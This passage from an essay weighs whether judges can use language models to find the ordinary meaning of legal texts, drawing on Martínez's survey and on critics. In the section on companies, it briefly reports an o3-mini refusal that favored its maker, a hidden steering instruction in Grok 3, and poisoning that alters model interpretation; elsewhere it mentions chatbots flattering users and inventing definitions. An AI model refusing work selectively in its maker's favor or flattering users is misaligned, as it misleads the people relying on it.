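On average, fewer than half of non-lawyers agreed with courts that relied on *ejusdem generis* or the last-antecedent rule. When a court used *ejusdem generis* to narrow a general phrase, an average of 38.7% of non-lawyers and 44.8% of lawyers agreed with its reading. The last-antecedent rule holds that a qualifying phrase applies only to the nearest item before it, so that in "cars and boats with engines" only the boats need engines. When courts relied on that rule, 43.3% of non-lawyers agreed. The result for *ejusdem generis* is surprising because earlier surveys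 found that people follow the canon when they read simple lists. Lists that lead to lawsuits may be less simple, or judges may misjudge what the items have in common.

A court that disagreed with most participants may still have been right. The judge had the rest of the document, earlier decisions and the parties' arguments, while the participants and the models saw the same one or two provisions and a question about the facts. Comparing how well courts and models matched the survey therefore favors the models somewhat.

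### What the models answered

Martínez tested seven OpenAI models. Four of them (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) answer without a separate reasoning stage, and he recorded their token probabilities for each answer. The other three (o1-mini, o1 and o3) are reasoning models. OpenAI does not release token probabilities for these, so he asked them each question three times.

| Compared answers | Disputes with the same answer, out of 180 |
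|---|---|
| Lawyer majority and lay majority | 146 |
| Court and lawyer majority | 143 |
| Court and lay majority | 139 |
| GPT-4 and lay majority | 140 |
| o3 and lawyer majority | 140 |

GPT-4 matched the lay majority more often than any other model, and o3 matched the lawyer majority most often. In the 157 disputes where Martínez found a clear lay majority, GPT-4 matched it 131 times (83.4%). It matched the lay majority in only nine of the other 23, which is no better than guessing, but disagreeing with a bare majority of a divided public is hardly an error. The lay majority was below 60% in 33 disputes, and only 23 disputes lacked a clear majority, so at least ten of the 157 clear majorities were below 60%.

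A regression found no significant difference between GPT-4 and the courts in how often they agreed with people (p = 0.112). This doesn't prove that they are equally good. GPT-4 agreed with people in 140 of 180 disputes, with a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points, so its true rate on disputes like these could be anywhere from 72% to 84%. The courts' rate is just as uncertain.

The difference between the two rates is more uncertain than either rate alone. If GPT-4's errors are unrelated to the courts', the margin of error for the difference is nearly nine points. GPT-4 could therefore be about eight points worse than the courts (14 of the 180 disputes) or about nine points better, and this experiment might not detect it. The range would be narrower if GPT-4 and the courts tended to get the same disputes wrong.

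Martínez also chose GPT-4 for this comparison because it had scored highest among the models without a reasoning stage. The highest of several similar scores is usually partly due to luck, so GPT-4 would probably do slightly worse on a new set of disputes.

He later added Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Any two models gave the same answer in more than 70% of disputes, which he considers a high rate of agreement. But if two models agree on 75% of disputes, a judge's choice between them determines the answer in the other quarter, even if both match the lay majority equally often. Newer models have since replaced all of those he tested.

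### Do reasoning models read like lawyers?

The insurance experiments did not include lawyers' answers, so they could not show whether reasoning moves a model toward lawyers' readings. Martínez's averages provide some initial evidence. The table shows, for each model, the average share of participants who gave the same answer as the model.

| Model | Non-lawyers | Lawyers | Difference in points |
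|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.6% | 63.5% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 67.2% | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6% | 67.4% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4 | highest of the seven | 70.4% | under 3 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 67.6% | 71.0% | +3.4 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 65.6% | 70.6% | +5.0 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 66.0% | highest of the seven | over 5 |
| Always choosing each group's majority answer | 74.7% | 77.3% | +2.6 |

In the last row, lawyers agree with one another slightly more than lay people do, so a model could agree with more lawyers than non-lawyers without interpreting text as a lawyer would. But the three reasoning models have the largest differences, all above 2.6 points.

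This fits the idea that reasoning moves a model toward lawyers' readings, but the evidence is weak. Martínez did not test for such an effect, and the three models are a small sample of related models from one company that differ from the other four in more than reasoning. GPT-4 has no reasoning stage, yet it agreed with nearly as many lawyers as o1 did. A preference for one answer might also explain the pattern, since a model inclined to say "no" would agree more with lawyers if they answered "no" more often than lay readers did. A better test would give these disputes to one model with and without reasoning, as Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider did with GPT-5 on insurance claims.

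### Predicting how readers divide

Martínez also asked the models to forecast what percentage of lawyers or non-lawyers would choose a given reading. GPT-4's forecasts picked the lay majority 73.7% of the time. Non-lawyers were right 63.4% of the time when predicting whether most other non-lawyers shared their reading, and lawyers were right 56.0% of the time when predicting lay opinion. The models were less accurate at predicting lawyers' answers. The best of them, GPT-4o, was right 70.4% of the time, significantly less often than lawyers themselves (73.0%).

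GPT-4's advantage over people is smaller than it looks. The participants estimated how many others shared their own reading, and Martínez counted an estimate as correct if it rightly placed the person in the majority (above 50%) or the minority (below 50%). Someone who always assumed that most people agreed with him would have been right whenever he was in the majority, which for non-lawyers was 74.7% of the time. GPT-4 was right 73.7% of the time, so it did not beat this rule. The participants did worse than the rule because they too often doubted that others agreed with them. A judge who only wants to know which reading is more popular might therefore do about as well by trusting his own reading.

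The forecasts were better at estimating the size of the majority. For lay answers, the model's forecast missed the true percentage by an average of 16.7 points. Non-lawyers' estimates missed by 22.7 points and lawyers' by 21.9, not much better than the 24.7-point average error from guessing 50% every time. For lawyers' answers, the average error was 22.4 points for the model and 20.9 for the lawyers.

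The average error depended heavily on how divided the readers were.

| Size of the majority | Model predicting lay answers | Non-lawyers predicting lay answers | Model predicting lawyers' answers | Lawyers predicting lawyers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | 19.4 | 24.5 | 35.6 | 28.8 |
| 60–69% | 18.6 | 26.1 | 27.9 | 27.8 |
| 70–79% | 19.2 | 24.4 | 30.8 | 22.8 |
| 80–89% | 12.8 | 21.6 | 15.6 | 18.3 |
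| 90% or more | 13.8 | 15.7 | 10.9 | 12.2 |

Martínez writes that the model's error did not increase on the most ambiguous disputes, and that its forecasts could therefore help a judge decide whether a text is clear enough. The figures in his appendix, shown in the table, contradict the first claim. The model's error in predicting lay answers was about 19 points in disputes with a majority below 80% and about 13 in the rest. Where lay readers were almost evenly split, a guess of 50% would have missed by less than ten points. The model still did better than non-lawyers in every row, so it might improve on a judge's hunch about how divided the public is. But neither is accurate enough to show when opinion is close.

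Asking a model the same yes-or-no question repeatedly reveals even less about how lay readers split. Martínez asked Gemini 2.0 Flash about each dispute 100 times at each of nine temperatures. The model gave its more common answer 97% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 95.7% at 2, the highest setting. Among non-lawyers, the more common answer got only 74.7%. At every temperature, the model's share of "yes" answers differed from the non-lawyers' share by more than 30 percentage points on average.

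A judge who repeated one of these 180 questions would nearly always get the same answer, however divided the public was. This is strong evidence against Newsom's suggestion in *Deleon* that small variations in a chatbot's answers may reflect how people vary. ChatGPT's mixed replies about the trampoline look unusual by comparison.

According to Martínez, asking for a percentage instead of repeating the question roughly halved the error. The comparison may not be exact, because the repeated answers came from Gemini and the percentage forecasts apparently came from an OpenAI model. The result is still better than what Engel and McAdams got when they asked GPT-3.5 for percentages.

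Worked examples improved the forecasts further. Before asking a model about a dispute, Martínez showed it between two and 18 other disputes, with the percentage of readers who had answered "yes" to each. Every number of examples he tried reduced the average error, and the predictions were still more accurate for lay readers than for lawyers. The examples always came from the same pair of canons as the new dispute. A judge using this method would first have to decide which canons the case was about and then find similar disputes with survey results. Martínez has put his data online, which would help with cases like the ones he studied.

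### Had the models seen the cases?

GPT-4 cannot have learned the survey's answers in advance, because OpenAI released it in 2023 and Martínez registered his plan for the survey in December 2024. But it could have learned the courts' rulings, which were public. The courts agreed with the lay majority in 139 disputes, so a program that only repeated their rulings would have scored just one fewer than GPT-4.

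Martínez tested whether the models recognized the disputes by asking them to name the case behind each question. GPT-4 correctly named 5% of the cases and GPT-4o named 10.6%. GPT-4 agreed with an average of 57.4% of lawyers on the cases it could name and 71.0% on the others. For GPT-4o, the averages were almost the same, at 68.5% and 67.5%. Recognizing a case therefore gave neither model a noticeable advantage, although GPT-4 named only about nine cases, too few to show much.

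The check could miss some contamination, because a model might have absorbed a ruling without being able to name the case from a short paraphrase. More convincing evidence comes from the disputes about *ejusdem generis* and the last-antecedent rule. In many of these, the model sided with most readers against the court, whereas a model repeating rulings would have sided with the court. Some contamination is still possible, but it probably does not explain most of GPT-4's score.

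### Equal to the courts, or wrong one time in five?

Martínez concludes that the models' predictions "reliably match, though do not exceed" those of judges who use canons and dictionaries. He thinks this is enough to make the models a useful supplement to those tools. Waldon and colleagues advise judges not to rely on direct queries to models at all, and to use a chatbot at most as a partner for testing arguments. Martínez thinks this advice may be more cautious than necessary, given the data, but he does not want models to decide whole cases.

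The same results can support the opposite conclusion. GPT-4 disagreed with the lay majority in 40 of the 180 disputes (22%), and in 26 of the 157 with a clear majority (17%). Purushothama and colleagues consider a similar error rate disqualifying. *Generative Misinterpretation* argues more generally that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". A reader can't tell from a "yes" alone whether it is wrong, and repeating the question rarely changes the answer.

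Martínez's comparison with the courts is a good reply to this. The courts disagreed with the lay majority in 41 disputes, and readers can't detect such a disagreement from a confidently written opinion either. Someone who rejects GPT-4 for being wrong one time in five should have similar doubts about canons and dictionaries. However, context that the participants never saw may justify some of the courts' 41 departures, and it can't justify GPT-4's.

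Equal scores also don't show that consulting GPT-4 would make a judge more accurate. That depends on how often the two make the same mistakes, which Martínez does not report. If their errors were unrelated, both would match the lay majority in about 108 of the 180 disputes, only one would in about 63, and neither would in about nine. The judge would then be right 92% of the time when the model agreed and about half the time when it disagreed, so a disagreement would be a reason to reconsider but wouldn't show which answer was right. If they usually made the same mistakes, the model would usually agree with the judge's wrong readings and make the judge more confident in them.

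The choice of cases limits what either side can conclude. Every judge in the sample had appealed to plain meaning, and Martínez acknowledges that readers might split quite differently over texts that courts call ambiguous. Judges are more likely to want help with ambiguous texts, as Newsom did with "landscaping".

Martínez also tested few wordings. He asked one yes-or-no question about each dispute, although GPT-4's answers in the insurance experiment could change with the format of the question. His closest test of this was a second prompt, which asked how likely a given reading was to be correct. With that prompt, GPT-4's average agreement with lawyers fell from 70.4% to 62.9%, which put it below GPT-4o, whose agreement barely moved, from 67.2% to 67.1%. The finding that GPT-4 equals the courts comes from the yes-or-no question, on which it did better.

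### His advice to judges

Martínez tells judges not to worry about temperature. This seems sound, at least for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which matched the lay majority in 137 or 138 disputes at every setting. He also thinks the choice among leading models matters little, and sees no benefit in paying for a reasoning model. That is reasonable if average accuracy is the only concern, but two models can give different answers in a sizable minority of disputes, so a judge would still learn something by using both.

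His most useful recommendation is that judges ask a model what percentage of lay readers would say a law covers turkeys, rather than whether the law covers them. Preferably, the judge would first give the model some disputes with known survey results. The judge should still treat the percentage as a rough estimate, because with an average error of nearly 17 points, a forecast of 65% is compatible with either an evenly divided public or a large majority.

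He also suggests using forecasts to correct overconfidence. Lawyers overestimated how many other lawyers shared their reading in 70.7% of cases, while the model overestimated agreement with its own reading in only 38.3%. A judge who is sure that everyone reads a clause his way would have reason to doubt that if the model forecast much less agreement.

Finally, he recommends the models for questions about lay usage and not for technical or professional meanings, because their forecasts were more accurate for lay opinion. But when he asked the models for their own "yes" or "no", o3, o1 and o1-mini agreed with more of the lawyers than of the non-lawyers. A judge who directly asks a reasoning model may therefore get an answer closer to a lawyer's reading than to the public's.

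## What a model's answer is evidence of

In Martínez's study, GPT-4's answers matched the lay majority about as often as the courts' rulings did. A judge who wants to cite such an answer still has to explain why it is evidence of how people use a word. Newsom reasoned that models learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing. Critics reply that the answer may come from something other than that writing, that companies and users can steer it, and that nobody can trace it to examples. Defenders point out that judges already rely on tools with some of the same faults.

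### Writing about words and using them

People use the word "landscaping" when they write "the landscaping crew put in a pond last week", and write about it when they define it or argue on a forum over whether a pond counts. Corpus linguists look for sentences like the one about the crew because its author was thinking about the yard, not the word. Models learn from both kinds of writing. Waldon and colleagues think that online definitions, textbooks and language forums are a large part of why chatbots can answer questions about language. When a judge asks whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, the chatbot may produce the kind of sentence people write in reply to such questions, without inferring anything from how people use the word.

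People often misstate the rules of their own language. Waldon and colleagues quote a forum user who said that the noun after "any" should always be singular, then gave "any of these boys" as another correct example. "I have not eaten any blueberries" refutes the rule, and the user would probably say "any blueberries" too. A model that learned from such a person's writing could also use "any" correctly and still state the wrong rule.

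In a 2023 experiment, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy looked for this kind of mismatch by comparing the probability a model assigns to a sentence with its answer when asked whether the sentence is good English. According to Waldon and colleagues, the models generally gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", but their answers could contradict those probabilities. Waldon and colleagues suggest, without having measured it, that in Snell's case a model might give the phrase "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment" a very low probability, compared with phrases about equally common activities, and still answer "yes" about the trampoline. Hu and Levy's example is about grammar, where speakers mostly agree, and their results may not carry over to the limits of a word's meaning or to newer models.

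Later training adds more statements about language, some of them poor. Waldon and colleagues looked through two public datasets that developers use to tune models. One, from the company Hugging Face, includes "what we have waited" as a paraphrase of "what we have expected". The other, from Nvidia, includes a reply that lists "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung" as rhymes for "flung". Only "stung" rhymes, but annotators gave the reply three out of four for helpfulness and two out of four for correctness.

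The researchers acknowledge that the few bad entries they found can't show how much such data affects a commercial chatbot. Choi compared base models with tuned ones on questions of ordinary meaning and found that the effect of tuning depended on the question and the model family. This fits the insurance experiment, in which tuning moved Gemma and Llama in opposite directions.

A defender of the models can argue that how a model reaches an answer doesn't matter if the answer is right. Lexicographers base definitions on usage, so a model that has learned many definitions has learned the conclusions of people who studied it. Martínez's results also suggest that the answers contain real information about lay readers, whatever its source. This is a good reply, but it abandons Newsom's argument, because the reason to trust the model becomes its record against surveys rather than the amount of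 text it learned from. Where an answer came from also affects how much it adds to other sources. If ChatGPT took its definition of "landscaping" from Wikipedia, a judge who cites both is relying on a single source.

### Reliability and what the answer measures

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein distinguish a reliability gap from an epistemic gap. The first concerns whether a method gives results consistent enough for a court to depend on, and the second concerns whether it measures what its users claim. They also reexamined Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiments and, as Waldon and colleagues report, found that the results depended heavily on minor choices in implementation.

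Even if models answered consistently, a judge would still not know whether their answers were good evidence of ordinary meaning. Suppose that a future chatbot answers "yes" to the trampoline question every day and under every wording, and that its competitors agree. The answer might reflect how homeowners use the word, or it might reflect contractors' advertisements, the Wikipedia definition, or Newsom's own published opinion. Any of these could produce the same steady answer, but only the homeowners' usage would be good evidence of ordinary meaning. A judge could not find out which one was responsible by asking again. In a real example of the problem, GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly stable answers about insurance claims that still fell short of matching those of lay readers.

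If a model correctly predicts lay readers' answers to many survey questions that weren't in its training data, a judge has some reason to trust its next prediction. But this reason applies only to similar questions and to the model that researchers tested, which its maker may have replaced by the time a judge wants to use it.

### The companies behind the models

Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that a commercial model reflects its maker's choices more than the way most people talk. A few dozen examples can be enough, they write, to teach a base model to follow instructions politely, and developers can just as easily make it talk like a cowboy. Developers can also add hidden instructions or filter the output. Users of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered an instruction to ignore sources claiming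 that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company's head of engineering said that an employee had added the instruction without asking and that the company had removed it.

Curl and colleagues also ran a small demonstration with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They asked it for examples of legislation that could inspire a law narrowly targeting large technology companies like OpenAI, and it refused. When they asked about OpenAI's competitor Anthropic instead, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

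The contrast is striking, but Waldon and colleagues do not report how often they repeated the test, and a refusal is easy to notice. None of their examples shows a company changing what its model tells people about an everyday word. They reply that a subtler change, such as training a model to read contracts in ways that favor Tesla, would be very hard to detect. They also cite an article by Henderson and others, who review evidence that adding a handful of altered documents to the training data can change how a model interprets a text. If that evidence holds, Newsom was too confident that planted pages would have no noticeable effect among billions of words.

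A company can also change a model's language without meaning to. ChatGPT uses "delve" much more often than Americans do, and Curl and colleagues attribute this to workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where much of the tuning data came from and the word is more common in formal English. This suggests that the habits of a fairly small group of workers can affect answers that a judge takes for general usage, though it does not mean that ChatGPT misunderstands what Americans call landscaping.

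The best precaution is to ask models from several companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no obvious stake in a landscaper's insurance claim, and a bias that served only one of them would probably make their models disagree. This would help less in a dispute over whether training a model "copies" a book, because all three companies would want the same answer. A downloadable model lets the user control the instructions and prevents unannounced changes, but its developer's training choices still affect its answers.

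### Who chooses the prompt

Textualists hope that evidence about usage will limit a judge's freedom to reach a preferred result. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) argue that models bring this freedom back, because someone has to choose the model, the wording of the prompt and the context to include. They compare this with the way judges pick dictionaries. In 2022, a federal judge in Florida struck down a rule requiring masks on public transportation. She found two dictionary senses of "sanitation", cleaning something and keeping it clean, and thought that only the second would cover masks. Her corpus search favored the first. Separate analyses of the case by Gries and colleagues and by Choi reached the opposite conclusion. Pruss and Allen expect "LLM shopping" to become the new version of this problem.

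Courts could respond by requiring everyone to use the same model and prompt, much as Kruse's website does. Pruss and Allen accept that this might make rulings more consistent and reduce the influence of individual judges' biases, but they object that it would transfer judges' discretion to whoever writes the prompt and the engineers who build the model. They cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models' answers to political survey questions represented some groups, including people over 65, worse than others. That study measured political opinions rather than word meanings, but older people may also use some words differently.

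The objection is correct that someone still has discretion, but the timing matters. Someone who writes a prompt before a dispute arises doesn't know which party it will help, while a judge who has read the briefs does. Fixing the prompt in advance therefore removes an important temptation to word it in one party's favor. A court would still have to choose which facts to include, whether to mention a rule's purpose, and how to describe that purpose. Pruss and Allen doubt that any one definition of relevant context would suit every legal text.

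### Traceability, and a comparison with other tools

An opposing lawyer can read the sentences that a corpus search for "landscaping" returns, object that six of the first ten come from advertisements, and run another search. Nobody can check a chatbot's conclusion this way, because nobody can find the sentences that led to it. Lee and Egbert make this objection in *Artificial Meaning?*, where they call the models' method "artificial rationalism". In a passage quoted by Pruss and Allen, Lee and Egbert say that a model's answer rests on "a single model's experience with language" and not on an empirical study.

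A judge could ask the chatbot for examples, but it might invent them, as Ministral invented a dictionary definition of "restrain". Chatbots that search the web can link to real pages, which makes checking easier, but Waldon and colleagues warn that the answer may misstate what those pages contain.

Lee and Egbert's description also fits a judge's intuition, which comes from one person's experience with language. Nobody can inspect the conversations and books that formed it. Dictionary editors collect examples, but a judge who quotes a definition seldom sees them. This supports Kruse's view that the proper comparison is with the tools judges already have. GPT-4's near tie with the courts suggests that models compare fairly well on accuracy.

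This reply largely answers the traceability objection when the alternative is intuition or a dictionary. It also answers part of the discretion objection, because judges can choose among dictionaries and canons too. It is much weaker when the alternative is a corpus search or a survey, because both sides can examine the data. It doesn't answer the objection about companies, because a dictionary publisher seldom has an interest in a lawsuit and can't change the copy on a judge's shelf.

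Curl and colleagues answer the comparison with dictionaries by arguing that judges may defer more to a chatbot. A dictionary defines "landscaping" and leaves the judge to decide whether installing the trampoline counts, whereas a chatbot will answer that question too. ChatGPT is also easier to use than a corpus, which takes time and skill to search. Waldon and colleagues add evidence that people tend not to look for contradictory information once they have accepted a computer's answer. Even if a chatbot is as accurate as a dictionary, it can do more damage if judges check it less.

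Curl and colleagues also reject the comparison between a chatbot and a law clerk, who may research or even draft an opinion. Judges choose and supervise their clerks, and most would be unhappy if a clerk took instructions from OpenAI.

### Meaning as a value judgment

Most of these arguments assume that ordinary meaning is a fact a good enough tool could find, but Pruss and Allen disagree. They point out that textualists themselves describe the ordinary reader as hypothetical. Barrett has called ordinary meaning "a construct", and Scalia and Garner define it by what words convey to *reasonable* people. Deciding what is reasonable requires a value judgment, so Pruss and Allen conclude that no study of real people can settle it.

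They illustrate the point with *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against an employee because of sex, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether it protects gay and transgender employees. Gorsuch wrote for the majority that it does, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men objects to something it would accept in a woman. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that a survey of every American in 1964 would have found hardly anyone who understood the law that way.

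Suppose Alito was right and a model could reproduce his imaginary survey perfectly. Gorsuch could still have ruled as he did, since he thought the words could apply to cases that people in 1964 had not expected. Alito thought those expectations helped show what the words meant. The two justices disagreed about which facts were relevant, and a more accurate survey would not have resolved that disagreement.

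Context creates a similar difficulty. Waldon and colleagues doubt that "vehicle" has one ordinary meaning for a survey or a chatbot to find. A ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" arguably doesn't cover roller skates, but a ban on "cars, bicycles, skateboards, wheelchairs, and other vehicles" arguably does. In Madrid's Retiro Park, which has a large lake, a ban on vehicles might include canoes. This difficulty is easier to handle than the disagreement in *Bostock*, because researchers can include the whole rule and its setting in the question.

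Pruss and Allen also argue that judges may not hand their decisions to the public. A judge who flipped a coin would remove her own bias but would not be doing her job, and they think the same of a judge who followed a poll or a model that imitates a poll. Newsom agrees that no judge should apply a chatbot's definition mechanically, so he and they differ mainly over whether judges would keep to that limit.

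A value judgment about reasonable readers can still depend on facts about real ones. If 95% of policyholders thought a clause covered them, a judge who ruled that no reasonable person could read it that way would need to explain why. Pruss and Allen accept that the imagined reader is based partly on how real people use language. Their argument therefore limits what surveys and models can settle, but does not make them irrelevant. It is a stronger objection to the claim that models could take judges' values out of interpretation.

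### Proposed rules for use

Even the critics accept that judges will or should use models for something. Curl and colleagues think AI research tools can help gather historical sources about a text. Pruss and Allen would rather keep models out of judging altogether, but they expect judges to ask models about "vehicle" anyway and want judges to treat the answer as no more definitive than a dictionary. They would never let a judge rely on a model to decide whether a parent who brought a stroller into the park broke the rule. Newsom made nearly the same distinction after *Snell*.

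Waldon and colleagues advise against direct queries but offer a checklist for responsible use. They prefer open models, which anyone can download, because the other party and an appeals court can then query the same model. They recommend recording the exact version, the complete prompts and replies, and all the settings, including the maximum reply length, because a low limit favors answers that need little explanation. They also recommend using several models and wordings, verifying factual claims independently, and getting help from experts in linguistics and AI.

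Following the checklist would make a query much easier to reproduce and somewhat harder to manipulate. It would not show that the answer reflects ordinary usage, because even a perfectly documented answer may repeat a definition from the training data. Waldon and colleagues suggest collecting corpus or experimental data to verify claims about usage, but only if time and resources permit. Open models may also be less accurate. Ministral did worse than GPT-4 in the insurance experiment, so a judge may have to choose between a model that others can examine and one whose answers are closer to the public's.

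Waldon and colleagues prefer what they call dialectical use, in which the model supplies arguments and the judge evaluates them. For this purpose, they had Ministral argue both sides of the question in *Deleon*, which was whether "physically restrained" requires tangible force. After the argument against, they asked for a definition that would fit its counterexamples. A judge could then have a model compare the two positions. They liken this to testing ideas on a clerk, whose advice may help a judge think but could never justify the ruling by itself.

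Ministral's arguments were uneven. The researchers doubted its use of "physically restrained" for a child who has to stay in a bedroom. But such a child holds back their own movements, while a protester held by police has no choice, and this contrast is close to the ambiguity the researchers identify in the phrase. They credit the exercise with leading to that discovery, though they are specialists in language and developed the point themselves by comparing published uses of "verbally restrained" and "politically restrained". A judge reading the same replies might have missed it.

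In February 2025, Waldon and colleagues sent their analysis to the United States Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines. Two months later, the commission proposed applying the extra levels only when someone's freedom of movement "was restricted through physical contact or confinement". The proposal is consistent with their reading, but the courts' disagreement had already given the commission a reason to act.

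Several objections to direct queries matter less here. A judge can evaluate an argument without knowing where the model got it, and varied answers are useful to someone looking for ideas. Waldon and colleagues therefore accept even closed commercial models for this purpose, as long as the judge verifies any factual claims. That may be too generous, because a company could still influence a judge through the arguments its model leaves out. Chatbots also tend to please their users, so a judge who reveals a preference may get a one-sided discussion, though asking for each side in a separate chat should help. Waldon and colleagues demonstrated the method on one phrase. They did not test whether it changes judges' minds or brings their readings closer to the public's, so it might mostly give judges better arguments for what they already believed.
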